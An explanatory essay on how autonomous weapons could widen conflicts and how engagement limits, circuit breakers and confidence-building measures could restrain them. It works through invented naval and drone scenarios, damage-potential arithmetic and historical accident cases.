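# Limiting escalation by autonomous weapons: engagement limits, circuit breakers and confidence-building measures

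## How autonomous weapons could widen a conflict, and three ways to restrain them

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Militaries want such weapons because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio link to an operator. These qualities also make the weapons' mistakes hard to stop. A weapon that misidentifies a target can attack again before anyone notices, and if the target belongs to a rival state, that state's forces may shoot back. Engineers, officers and diplomats have proposed three kinds of restraint: limits that commanders set before a mission, mechanisms that stop a weapon while it operates, and arrangements between adversaries about how their forces behave and communicate.

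### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above follows US policy, Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that states have no agreed definition, and the US one may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition and adds that, as a result, the user of such a weapon does not choose, and may not know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

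Analysts classify weapons by what a person can do while the weapon is operating. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack or choose the target before launch. The American HARM missile, which homes in on radar signals, fits this category because its crew chooses the radar before firing. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval, but a person supervises and can stop it. The Aegis air defence system on warships has such a mode for attacks that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Scharre (2018) counts at least 30 countries with similar defensive systems. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene until the weapon has finished. Israel's Harpy, a drone with a warhead, circles over a wide area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

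*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares HARM and Harpy because both hunt radars. Even with identical sensors and targeting software, they would differ in whether a person or the weapon picks the radar. This difference is separate from how intelligent the machine is, since even a very simple weapon such as a sea mine can strike without a person choosing the target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that the three degrees of control are not legal categories. How much control a person has depends on the weapon's design, how a unit uses it, and whether there is time to intervene.

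At the end of 2026, autonomous weapons are in combat use, apparently in small numbers. Russia and Ukraine both routinely fly drones whose operator picks the target and whose software steers the last seconds, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. On 6 July, operators sent a Russian drone without a radio link to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, where its software chose what to hit. It missed and killed three civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, classes the strike as fully autonomous. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) ranks it as less autonomous than Russia's V2U, a drone that can find its own targets after launch, and estimates that drones with AI functions are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed.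 The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes new US doctrine that foresees a possible need for "completely autonomous systems".

### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

The basic failure is an unintended engagement, an attack on something the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or the operators' own side. When they are a rival's forces, the attack can also cause accidental escalation, in which a conflict widens because of an accident or an action nobody ordered.

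*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes inadvertent escalation as an intentional act that crosses an adversary's red line without the acting state knowing it. For example, a navy might send armed unmanned boats on what it regards as a routine patrol, through waters where its rival regards any armed vessel as an invasion. In deliberate escalation, a government widens the fight because it expects to gain by it.

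Autonomous weapons make accident and inadvertence harder to tell apart, because a weapon can work exactly as programmed and still do something its commander would never have ordered. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the instruction "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can act on that, but the report held that no AI system of its day could. Today's large language models can at least parse the sentence, but the cheap weapons now in use run much narrower software, often a classifier trained to recognise a single class of object, and still can't act on such an instruction.

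A mechanism that detects malfunctions will catch a broken weapon but miss one that is correctly following a bad rule. The useful restraints in the second case are tighter limits on what the weapon may do, circuit breakers that respond to any shooting, whether or not a weapon has malfunctioned, and an understanding with the other side about what its forces will do and how to interpret their actions.

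The three restraints do little against deliberate escalation. A government that wants a wider war can raise its own engagement limits, switch off its own circuit breakers and break its agreements. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) cites the deadly clashes from 2020 between Indian and Chinese troops on a border where several agreements restricted both armies. The agreements may still have saved lives, since the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms.

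### A crisis in a disputed strait

In an invented case, two navies, A and B, patrol a strait that both governments claim. Each navy has six armed unmanned boats in the south of the strait and six more 30 kilometres to the north. Each boat carries four small missiles, and operators ashore can halt their boats by satellite. All the boats may fire on any vessel of a type that has attacked their own side. A's boats may also fire on a vessel that approaches at high speed and ignores a radio warning. Each rule on its own looks like ordinary self-defence.

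**Minute 0.** At 2:10 a.m., one of B's boats swerves to avoid a fishing net and ends up pointed at one of A's boats. A's software classifies the manoeuvre as an attack run and broadcasts a warning. B's boat has no software that recognises the message, so it holds its course.

**At minute 1,** A's boat fires on B's boat and sinks it, though nothing has malfunctioned. Within seconds, two of B's other boats fire at the attacker, and the rest of A's southern group fires at those two.

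**Minute 2.** Data links carry the label "hostile" to the boats in the north, where the two groups have been passing each other peacefully but now open fire.

Between minutes 3 and 5, A's operator sees an alarm, spends a minute working out whether the attack is real, and sends the halt command. Jamming stops the command from reaching two of the boats. B's operator has watched one boat after another disappear and sends no halt command.

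**Minute 6.** A missile from one of B's boats hits a crewed patrol ship of A's and kills eleven sailors.

**At minute 15**, the two fleet headquarters have different records of the same event. A's log begins with an attack run, while B's begins with an unprovoked sinking.

**At minute 40**, the heads of government hear of it. Admirals on both sides are already asking for permission to fire before they lose ships in port, and whatever the leaders order now will be deliberate.

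The first kind of restraint, an engagement limit, is set before minute 0. It restricts how many attacks a weapon may make, where, for how long or against what. The 24 boats carry 96 missiles in total. If each boat could fire only one before a person approved more, they could fire at most 24 unsupervised. A rule against firing on any vessel that has not fired first would have prevented the sinking, but A would lose a boat whenever an attack run turned out to be real.

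Stops take effect from minute 1 onwards. A circuit breaker halts a system when a preset warning condition, the trip condition, occurs, and keeps it halted until someone deliberately restarts it. If A had set its breaker to halt the whole force after any of its own boats fired, A would have fired only one missile, and its northern boats would never have opened fire. But B's boats would have kept firing at boats that no longer fired back, and a commander who foresees that may be reluctant to install the breaker. The operator's halt command at minute 4 was a manual version of the same stop, but it came late and did not reach every boat.

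Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are arrangements between adversaries, such as notifications, agreed conduct and hotlines, that lower the risk of war by mistake without necessarily reducing weapons. A standard warning signal that both navies' software recognised could have ended the incident at minute 0. A hotline could have helped between minutes 6 and 15, when B needed a way to tell A about the fishing net and A needed some reason to believe it. The 2024 CNAS report recommends standard signals for unmanned vessels and aircraft, along with a way for a state to show that it has lost control of one. Of the three families, only CBMs require the rival's cooperation, and according to the report, successful agreements have been rare.

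### The flash war idea

The strait is a small version of what Paul Scharre, then an analyst at CNAS, named a flash war, a hypothetical conflict that spreads through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. The name plays on the flash crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped drive US share prices down by nearly a tenth in minutes. Scharre drew the comparison for UN delegates in April 2015, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, and argued that countries need "rules of the road" for their algorithms because they will not share them. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published the same week, proposed "human circuit breakers" as the remedy.

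In the following year's report on operational risk, Scharre described the main weakness of the analogy. Stock market regulators can halt trading for everyone, but no arbiter can call "time out" in a war. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), in Foreign Policy, makes the same point. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, added that nobody could test or train in advance for how two adversaries' systems would interact. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists flash war among the dangers of automating national defences.

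So far, these arguments all rest on analogy. A flash war requires two automated forces reacting to each other, but in the strikes reported from Ukraine, a drone attacks something on the ground.

Speed alone would not cause runaway escalation, which also depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes on average. Call this number the reply ratio, *r*. A first attack leads on average to *r* replies, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* stays below 1, the exchange dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including the first, which is two attacks when *r* is 0.5. If *r* is 2, the tenth round of replies alone would average 1,024 attacks if the ammunition lasted. Faster machines fit more rounds into the time before a person steps in, so speed is dangerous when the ratio is above 1 but makes little difference to the total when it is well below 1. A confidence-building measure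 or a stricter firing rule lowers the ratio, a circuit breaker stops further rounds, and a limit on ammunition caps the total whatever the ratio is.

### How likely is any of this?

The historical record supports the sceptics. The 2024 CNAS report acknowledges that few major wars have grown out of accidental clashes between ships or aircraft, though it counts the Cuban Missile Crisis as a close call. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* states more bluntly that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times and have not led to escalation. In the terms used above, the reply ratio between wary states has usually been well under 1.

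Unmanned forces might reduce the risk of escalation. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. The drone crashed, but no fighting between the two countries followed. A government can let an incident drop more easily when it has lost a machine rather than a crew.

One collision is thin evidence, however, and using unmanned forces may also make escalation more likely, because leaders who expect no deaths may send them into places where they would not risk a crew. The 2021 CNAS report raises this possibility and notes that drones have already figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. It also takes a person to decide not to retaliate for a loss. The boats in the strait had a rule for returning fire but no rule for holding back, and by minute 6 sailors had also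 died.

A more basic difficulty with the historical record is that people made the decisions in it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and correctly reported a malfunction. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. Still, the record of past accidents that did not escalate includes many moments when someone could hesitate. A force that returns fire automatically removes some of those moments, and the record provides rather little evidence about what happens without them.

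The other part of the reply is the incentive to strike first. In missile warfare at sea, the 2024 CNAS report argues, the larger fleet almost always wins if technology and training are roughly equal, and a surprise salvo can change which fleet is larger within minutes. If a fleet of eight ships fires first and disables four of the enemy's ten, it then outnumbers the enemy eight to six. Both sides know this, so each has a reason to fire as soon as it believes the other is about to. The report finds the same incentive in Chinese plans to hit aircraft on the ground and command posts while their staff are still inside. It adds that Washington and Beijing have lacked working military links like those Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War, and would probably disagree about whose waters the incident happened in.

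That incentive comes from missiles and would exist without autonomous weapons. The autonomous boats change how far a crisis has gone before it reaches the leaders who feel that incentive. Past leaders mostly had to deal with a collision or a single shot. In the strait, the battle is already over when leaders hear of it, and they have two incompatible accounts of how it began and an admiral on the line who wants an answer in minutes. The sceptics' record justifies a low estimate of the risk that any one incident will escalate, but it is a poor guide to how that risk changes as armed unmanned patrols multiply. The risk also depends heavily on how large the first failure is by the time anyone can stop it.

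## Estimating how much harm a failing weapon could do before it is stopped

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition. The estimate does not include how likely the failure is. An engineer may be confident that a targeting program will rarely mistake a fishing boat for a warship, but should still want to know how many fishing boats it would sink if it made that mistake.

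UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, counts any loss of a weapon's intended function as a failure, even if the weapon keeps running but behaves very differently than intended. Possible causes include coding errors, poor training, jamming, decoys and a change in the situation after launch. Nobody can know in advance which of these will occur, but an analyst can estimate the weapon's damage potential without that knowledge.

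### What damage potential depends on

The estimate starts with the weapon's inherent hazard, meaning how it is armed and what it attacks. A drone with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

The harm also depends on the delay between the start of a failure and its correction. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can end the failure at the next request. A supervisor on the loop has to notice the failure, work out what is wrong and get a command through to the weapon. When nobody can intervene, the delay lasts until the mission ends. How much harm the weapon can do during the delay depends on how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how much ammunition it carries (its magazine depth). Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000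 pounds of ordnance with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol, though both could be fully autonomous.

Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation, because identical software has identical flaws. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. This was a common-mode failure, in which the same fault appears at once in every weapon that shares a design or software. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

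The US Navy had a milder case in May 2025, reported in The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril, when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The boats got in the way of other vessels but did no worse, because the software stopped them when something went wrong. In a battle, a group of motionless boats would be an easy target.

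### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre adds two hypothetical drones, which fire HARM-like missiles and then fly home, to the comparison of HARM and Harpy. He supposes that all four weapons use the same targeting software and that it starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

A high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker is active for only a short time over a small area. It can hit the wrong object only if it finds that object in that area during that time. If that happens, the crew can stop firing HARMs.

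A Harpy stays up for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, and searches a wide area throughout. It is therefore much more likely to encounter something it mistakes for a target, though it can hit only one wrong target because it destroys itself in the attack. Its operators can stop launching more but may have no way to recall those already in the air.

The semi-autonomous drone searches as widely as the Harpy. When it finds what it takes to be a radar, it sends the details, possibly with a picture, to a person who must approve each missile before it is fired. Scharre therefore rates its damage potential as limited, like a HARM's. The fully autonomous drone needs no approval, so it could stay airborne for 8 to 24 hours, roam for thousands of miles and attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles. A drone that ignored commands would be a problem even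 if it didn't fire, because its own side would have to treat the area as an accidental minefield.

A wide search alone therefore does not make a failing weapon very destructive. The semi-autonomous drone searches for hours, but the harm it could do is still close to the HARM's, provided the person approving each attack properly checks what it has found. That check can fail, as it did in 2003 when an American crew approved a Patriot missile shot that destroyed a British jet. The last drone could do much more harm because it can both search for hours and attack repeatedly without human approval.

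The drones can also return from a mission, which the Harpy cannot, and this difference matters more for escalation. Launching a Harpy is therefore already a decision to use force, whereas commanders can send a drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If that drone selects its own targets, it could start the fighting without a commander having decided to use force.

Some of the newest armed drones are single-use, like the Harpy. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Navy drove a small unmanned boat with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship, days after another type of American drone boat made a one-way attack in combat at Bandar Abbas. Because such a boat can attack only once, the damage if an autonomous one failed would depend on how many others its operators had launched before they noticed.

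### A worked example

Take an invented force of 20 armed drones that run the same software. Each carries six missiles. A fault appears in all of them at once, each drone begins attacking the wrong targets at a rate of one every two minutes, and people need eight minutes to stop them. If *N* is the number of drones, *M* the magazine, *a* the attacks per minute and *T* the delay in minutes, then

total attacks = *N* × (the smaller of *M* and *a* × *T*)

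In eight minutes each drone makes 0.5 × 8 = 4 attacks, fewer than the six missiles it carries, so the 20 drones make 20 × 4 = 80 attacks. If nobody can intervene, each drone fires all six missiles and the total is 120.

Stopping the drones after eight minutes prevents only a third of the attacks. Stopping them after twelve would prevent none, because every magazine would already be empty. If the drones attack faster, they must be stopped sooner to keep the damage the same. At one attack a minute, all 20 would run out of ammunition after six minutes, before the operators' eight-minute stop took effect.

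Eight minutes may also be optimistic. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the cause, even though the astronauts had heard the bang and felt the jolt. An operator doesn't always need to know the cause before pressing a stop button, but does need to be confident enough that something is wrong to justify disarming 20 drones in what may be a real battle.

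The formula gives a worst case because it assumes that every drone fails and always has something to shoot at. Over an empty stretch of sea, the drones would run out of wrong targets within reach before they ran out of missiles or were stopped. The formula also counts attacks rather than harm. Some missiles will miss, and 80 small warheads would usually do less harm than 80 large bombs.

### When the other side fires back

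The estimate so far assumes that only one side fires. If each attack provokes 0.8 further attacks on average (a reply ratio *r* of 0.8), one attack leads to an average of five, including the first.

Not all of the 80 wrong attacks would draw a reply, since some would hit fishing boats or the drones' own side. Suppose 20 of them hit a rival's forces. Those 20 and the attacks that follow from them come to 100, and the other 60 bring the total to 160. If the ratio is 0.9 instead, the 100 becomes 200 and the total is 260. A small change in the ratio affects the total much more when the ratio is close to 1 than when it is low.

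If *r* = 1.2 and neither side runs short of missiles, one attack leads on average to a total of about 32 attacks after ten rounds of replies, and 20 attacks lead to about 640.

These are averages, and single incidents vary widely around them. If the number of replies to each attack follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, fighting tends to spread, but a single attack still has about a 69% chance of starting an exchange that dies out without intervention. If a burst of 20 shots starts 20 separate exchanges, the chance that all of them die out is roughly one in 1,900. A history of isolated shots and collisions that died out is therefore weak evidence about a weapon that can fire in bursts.

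This calculation treats each exchange as separate, but real exchanges are linked. A government can end them all at once by ordering its forces to hold fire, or escalate them all if it decides it is under general attack. The ratio is a way of thinking about the problem, and nobody has measured it for autonomous forces.

The brakes act on different quantities:

| Quantity | Value in the example | Brakes that change it |
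|---|---|---|
| Weapons sharing the fault (*N*) | 20 | Limits on how many weapons a side deploys |
| Magazine (*M*) | 6 missiles | Ammunition limits for each mission |
| Attack rate (*a*) | 0.5 a minute | Required approvals or pauses between attacks |
| Delay (*T*) | 8 minutes | Circuit breakers, operators' stop commands, time limits |
| Wrong targets within reach | More than the drones can attack | Limits on area, time and types of target |
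| Reply ratio (*r*) | 0.8, 0.9 or 1.2 | Agreed rules, hotlines, stricter firing rules |

A navy controls all of these except the reply ratio, which depends partly on the rival. The quantities also interact. With an eight-minute delay, each drone makes only four attacks, so cutting the magazine from six missiles to five would not reduce the number of attacks.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

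Even if failures are rare, their size still matters, because a low error rate produces many errors over enough encounters. Scharre gives the example of a weapon that tests confirm has a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking its own side. Officials could reasonably think it safe, but it would make about 100 such errors over a million encounters. That many encounters is plausible, since Pentagon advisers put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war in the millions. At the same error rate, if each of the 20 drones classified 100 vessels a day, the force would make one such error every five days.

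Whether the drones fail independently or together also matters. Suppose each drone has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on any mission. If the drones fail independently, about one mission in 50 goes wrong, nearly always because a single drone makes four bad attacks. If they all share one fault, 999 missions in 1,000 pass without trouble and the other one has 80 bad attacks. The average is the same, 0.08 bad attacks per mission, but after 200 missions the force with the shared fault would have about an 82% chance of a clean record, against 2% for the other force. Its commanders might well take that clean record as a reason to relax.

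### Normal accidents and careful organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and as tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly affects others and leaves little time to react.

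At Three Mile Island, several faults, none of them serious alone, combined within 13 seconds. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, then stuck open while its indicator light failed. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes.

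UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled. Unarmed drones already have accidents of the kind such systems produce. During a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles* attributes that crash and an earlier accident to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

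Contrary to Perrow, there is a good deal of evidence that careful organisations can run dangerous machines for decades with few accidents. The best military example is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy set up after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. It covers every system that touches seawater or that a crew would need to recover from flooding. According to NAVSEA's *USS Thresher* (2023), the Navy keeps the certification records for a submarine's whole life, and some of them trace the metal back to the quarry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which held SUBSAFE up as a model for NASA after the loss of a second space shuttle, stresses that managers responsible for cost and schedule can't relax a safety requirement without approval from the independent bodies that set the requirements and check compliance.

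The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between the First World War and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 more by 2023. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the number of losses depends on how one counts them, and submarines also changed a great deal over the century. Still, counting rules are unlikely to explain a drop that large. By 2003, the Navy's reactor programme had similarly accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

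So Perrow was too pessimistic, at least about some systems. Dulac and colleagues think this is because he considered only one remedy, redundancy, and backup devices add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it or loosening the links between its parts, without adding anything that can break.

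Dulac and colleagues are just as critical of researchers who hold that a good organisation can make complex systems safe. Those researchers studied air traffic control, where designers had deliberately kept aircraft and sectors apart, and peacetime aircraft carriers, whose captains can call off flights in bad weather. In war, speed and the mission compete with safety. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war, but they point to the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, as a sign of how combat affects a careful crew.

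For autonomous weapons this objection seems to me the decisive one.

Water pressure acts on every weld of a submarine equally, but an enemy would look for an autonomous weapon's weak points. Scharre also doubts that other countries would adopt the SUBSAFE model. Soviet and Russian submarines have had a far higher accident rate than American ones, and many more countries will own autonomous weapons than nuclear submarines. The expense of keeping lifelong records for every part is also much easier to justify for a submarine than for a drone designed to crash into its target.

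According to *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), the Pentagon requires a joint safety review of any munition that US forces might use in joint operations, and initial safety work should be complete before full engineering development begins. But Hall, then an autonomy analyst on the Joint Staff, acknowledges that operators find it increasingly difficult to predict how an autonomous weapon will perform against an enemy who adapts.

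### Why failure probabilities are hard to estimate

After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff how likely they had thought such a loss was. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 flights and managers at 1 in 100,000, a thousandfold difference even though both groups had full access to the shuttle. In all, the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

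Part of the trouble is that people get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that for years before each shuttle accident, NASA's experts saw the fault that would cause it, damaged seals in one case and falling foam in the other, and repeatedly reclassified it as normal. If a drone kept mislabeling fishing boats in exercises, people could likewise come to accept the error as a known quirk.

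Testing helps, but it takes many trials to show that a weapon's error rate is very low. To be 95% confident that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters in a row without an error. The test encounters also have to resemble the ones the weapon will meet in war, and a significant change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

Modern AI makes it harder to judge how closely test conditions resemble those in which a weapon will be used. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to pass the European tests can make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical landscapes. The fault affects every copy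 of the weapon in the region, and operators may be slow to notice it and stop them because they cannot easily see why the software chose a target.

Damage potential is easier to estimate than the probability of failure. As Dulac and colleagues observe, a shipbuilder can fit lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. Nobody knows the chance that the 20 drones will fail together, but their owner knows how many missiles each one carries and can time in a drill how long the operators take to stop them. The drill time is the least reliable of these figures. Operators who stop the drones in eight minutes during a drill might be unable to stop them at all if an enemy jams the radio link, and in that case the owner should plan for all 120 missiles being fired.

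## Setting limits on ammunition, targets, area and time for each mission

An owner who has to plan for 20 drones firing all 120 of their missiles can lower that number by loading fewer missiles. Carrying fewer missiles is a physical limit, as is a small fuel tank. Software enforces other engagement limits, and the rest are orders to the people who load, launch and supervise the weapon.

### Ammunition and attacks per authorisation

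If ground crews load two missiles on each drone instead of six, the shared fault causes 20 × 2 = 40 wrong attacks instead of 80. The operators' eight-minute delay no longer affects the total, because each drone has fired both missiles after four minutes. The total stays at 40 even if an enemy jams the radio link.

The limit makes the drones less effective against a mass attack. Suppose a rival sends 60 explosive boats, and each missile has an 80% chance of destroying one. With 120 missiles, the drones can fire two at every boat, and two or three boats get through on average. With 40 missiles, an average of 28 get through. An enemy who knows the limit can also send cheap decoys first to use up the missiles. The navy could respond by launching 60 drones with two missiles each, but that would put 120 missiles back in the air under the same software.

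A commander might accept the smaller load on a peacetime patrol, where the main danger is starting a fight by mistake, and go back to six missiles once a war has begun. The plan fails if the war begins with a surprise attack on the patrol.

Another option is to leave six missiles on each drone but allow only one attack before a person authorises the next. The fault then causes 20 wrong attacks, provided that whoever receives the requests for a second attack notices that something is wrong. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate called such a limit "a very practical way" to keep a weapon's results in line with its commander's intentions.

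Authorisations take time, however. The first 20 missiles would destroy about 16 of the 60 boats, leaving 44. If a single operator needs 30 seconds for each authorisation, approving one more missile for each remaining boat takes 22 minutes, and a boat travelling at 40 knots covers 27 kilometres in that time. Adding operators or authorising shots in batches of five would shorten the wait, but a batch of five would let a faulty drone fire all its remaining missiles.

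Singapore's delegate raised a similar difficulty about air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. A commander may have to let an air-defence weapon fire any number of shots and limit its targets instead.

### Why physical limits survive software faults

A drone that carries two missiles cannot fire a third, whatever its software does. The limit of one attack per authorisation is more fragile because it depends on code to count attacks, verify each authorisation and block the firing signal until one arrives. If a fault affects only the target-recognition software, the counter keeps working and the total stays at 20. If a bad update damages both, or the computer restarts after each shot and resets the count to zero, each drone can fire all six of its missiles. A single software error can disable several systems, as happened when the F-22s crossed the date line and lost their navigation,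 fuel and communications systems.

The two limits work well together. With two missiles loaded and one attack allowed per authorisation, a targeting fault causes 20 wrong attacks and a wider software failure causes at most 40.

Engineers can also make a software limit more reliable by moving it to a separate device, with its own processor and sensors, that can block a shot but never trigger one. Suppose the targeting software fails on one mission in 1,000 and the device on one in 100. If they fail independently, both fail on one mission in 100,000. A shared power supply or a maintenance error that affects both would make joint failures more common. The device will also sometimes block a shot that the crew needs.

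Orders are the easiest limits to change and the easiest to break. A crew ordered to load two missiles can load six by mistake, or because a nervous commander overrules the order. But commanders can adapt orders to events no engineer foresaw, such as peace talks that opened that morning.

Even a physical limit only caps the number of mistakes. Both missiles may still hit the same ferry.

### Types of target

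Militaries mostly aim autonomous weapons at incoming missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present and with an operator supervising. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross first published in October 2025, describes this practice and warns that militaries are starting to relax these limits. Under the law of war, missiles, radars and warships are military objectives by nature, but a lorry or a bridge becomes one only through its use or intended use. The signs of that use are often too subtle for a weapon that matches objects to a general profile.

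The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In a working paper presented in August, ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

Hardware can enforce part of such a limit. A seeker that detects only radar signals can't home in on an object that emits none, though it may mistake a fishing boat's navigation radar for a warship's. Software has to enforce most of the limit, often using the same classifier whose errors the limit is supposed to contain. If the classifier labels a ferry as a warship, the weapon could attack the ferry even under a rule that permits attacks only on warships.

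A limit on target length can help as a cruder second check, because a ship's length is usually easier to judge than its purpose. If the boats in the strait had been unable to fire on anything longer than 15 metres, the missile at minute 6 would probably not have killed eleven sailors on a patrol ship. But the boats would also have been unable to fire on a larger attacker, and a rival who worked out the rule could exploit it by building longer boats.

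A weapon limited to one type of target still counts as autonomous under the UN group's definition, because the weapon itself selects which objects of that type to attack. The group's chair explained this hours before the group adopted its report in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Area and duration

Limits on area and time reduce the number of things that a weapon can mistake for a target. A drone that searches within 10 kilometres of a point for two hours covers a quarter of the area, for a quarter of the time, of one that searches within 20 kilometres for eight hours. If the number of vessels they met fell to a sixteenth as a result, the 20 drones in the earlier example would attack a wrong target every 80 days instead of every five.

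The ICRC's main argument for these limits is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether every attack it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time before it shuts down. The larger the area and the longer the mission, the more likely something will change and make that judgement wrong. The risk is greatest in and around towns.

Limits on area and time don't help if the situation changes inside the permitted area before the time runs out. For example, a commander might authorise a drone to patrol an empty stretch of sea for four hours. In the second hour, a damaged ferry drifts in with a rival's coastguard ship beside it. The drone is still within both limits, but the commander would never have sent it into that situation. With a one-hour limit, somebody would have had to look at the area again before the ferry arrived, but the navy would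 need four authorisations, and perhaps four launches, for the same coverage.

Time limits also leave gaps in a defence. A weapon that switches off at six o'clock cannot stop an attack at five past six, and an enemy who watches for long enough may learn the schedule.

Physical limits on area tend to be either very tight or very loose. Many of today's autonomous weapons are fixed in place, as the ICRC notes, so they can attack only what comes within range. Fuel is the only physical limit on how far a mobile weapon can go, and a boat that can sustain 40 knots for ten hours could travel 740 kilometres. To set a limit between these extremes, commanders rely on a geofence, software that compares the weapon's position with a boundary on a map.

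A geofence fails if the position is wrong, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation or broadcast false signals. Bad data can also cause accidents without enemy interference. In Afghanistan in December 2001, an American air controller changed the battery in a satellite navigation receiver, which restarted showing its own position instead of the target's. The bomb flew accurately to those coordinates and killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

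Planners can allow for such errors by adding a margin. If a boat's position may be off by three kilometres, its geofence should lie at least three kilometres inside the line it must not cross. If the boat also carries missiles with a range of eight kilometres, a geofence that restricts only the boat needs a margin of 11 kilometres, because the missiles could cross the line even if the boat did not. In a narrow strait, that margin could leave the boat almost nowhere to patrol.

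### Shutting down at the end of the mission

A weapon should become harmless when its time limit expires, even if nobody can reach it. States first agreed on a version of this rule for sea mines. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the navy's control.

The landmine rules that states adopted in 1996 set numerical standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs down. This backup is a physical limit, since a flat battery stops the mine whatever the rest of its electronics do. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 mines may still work.

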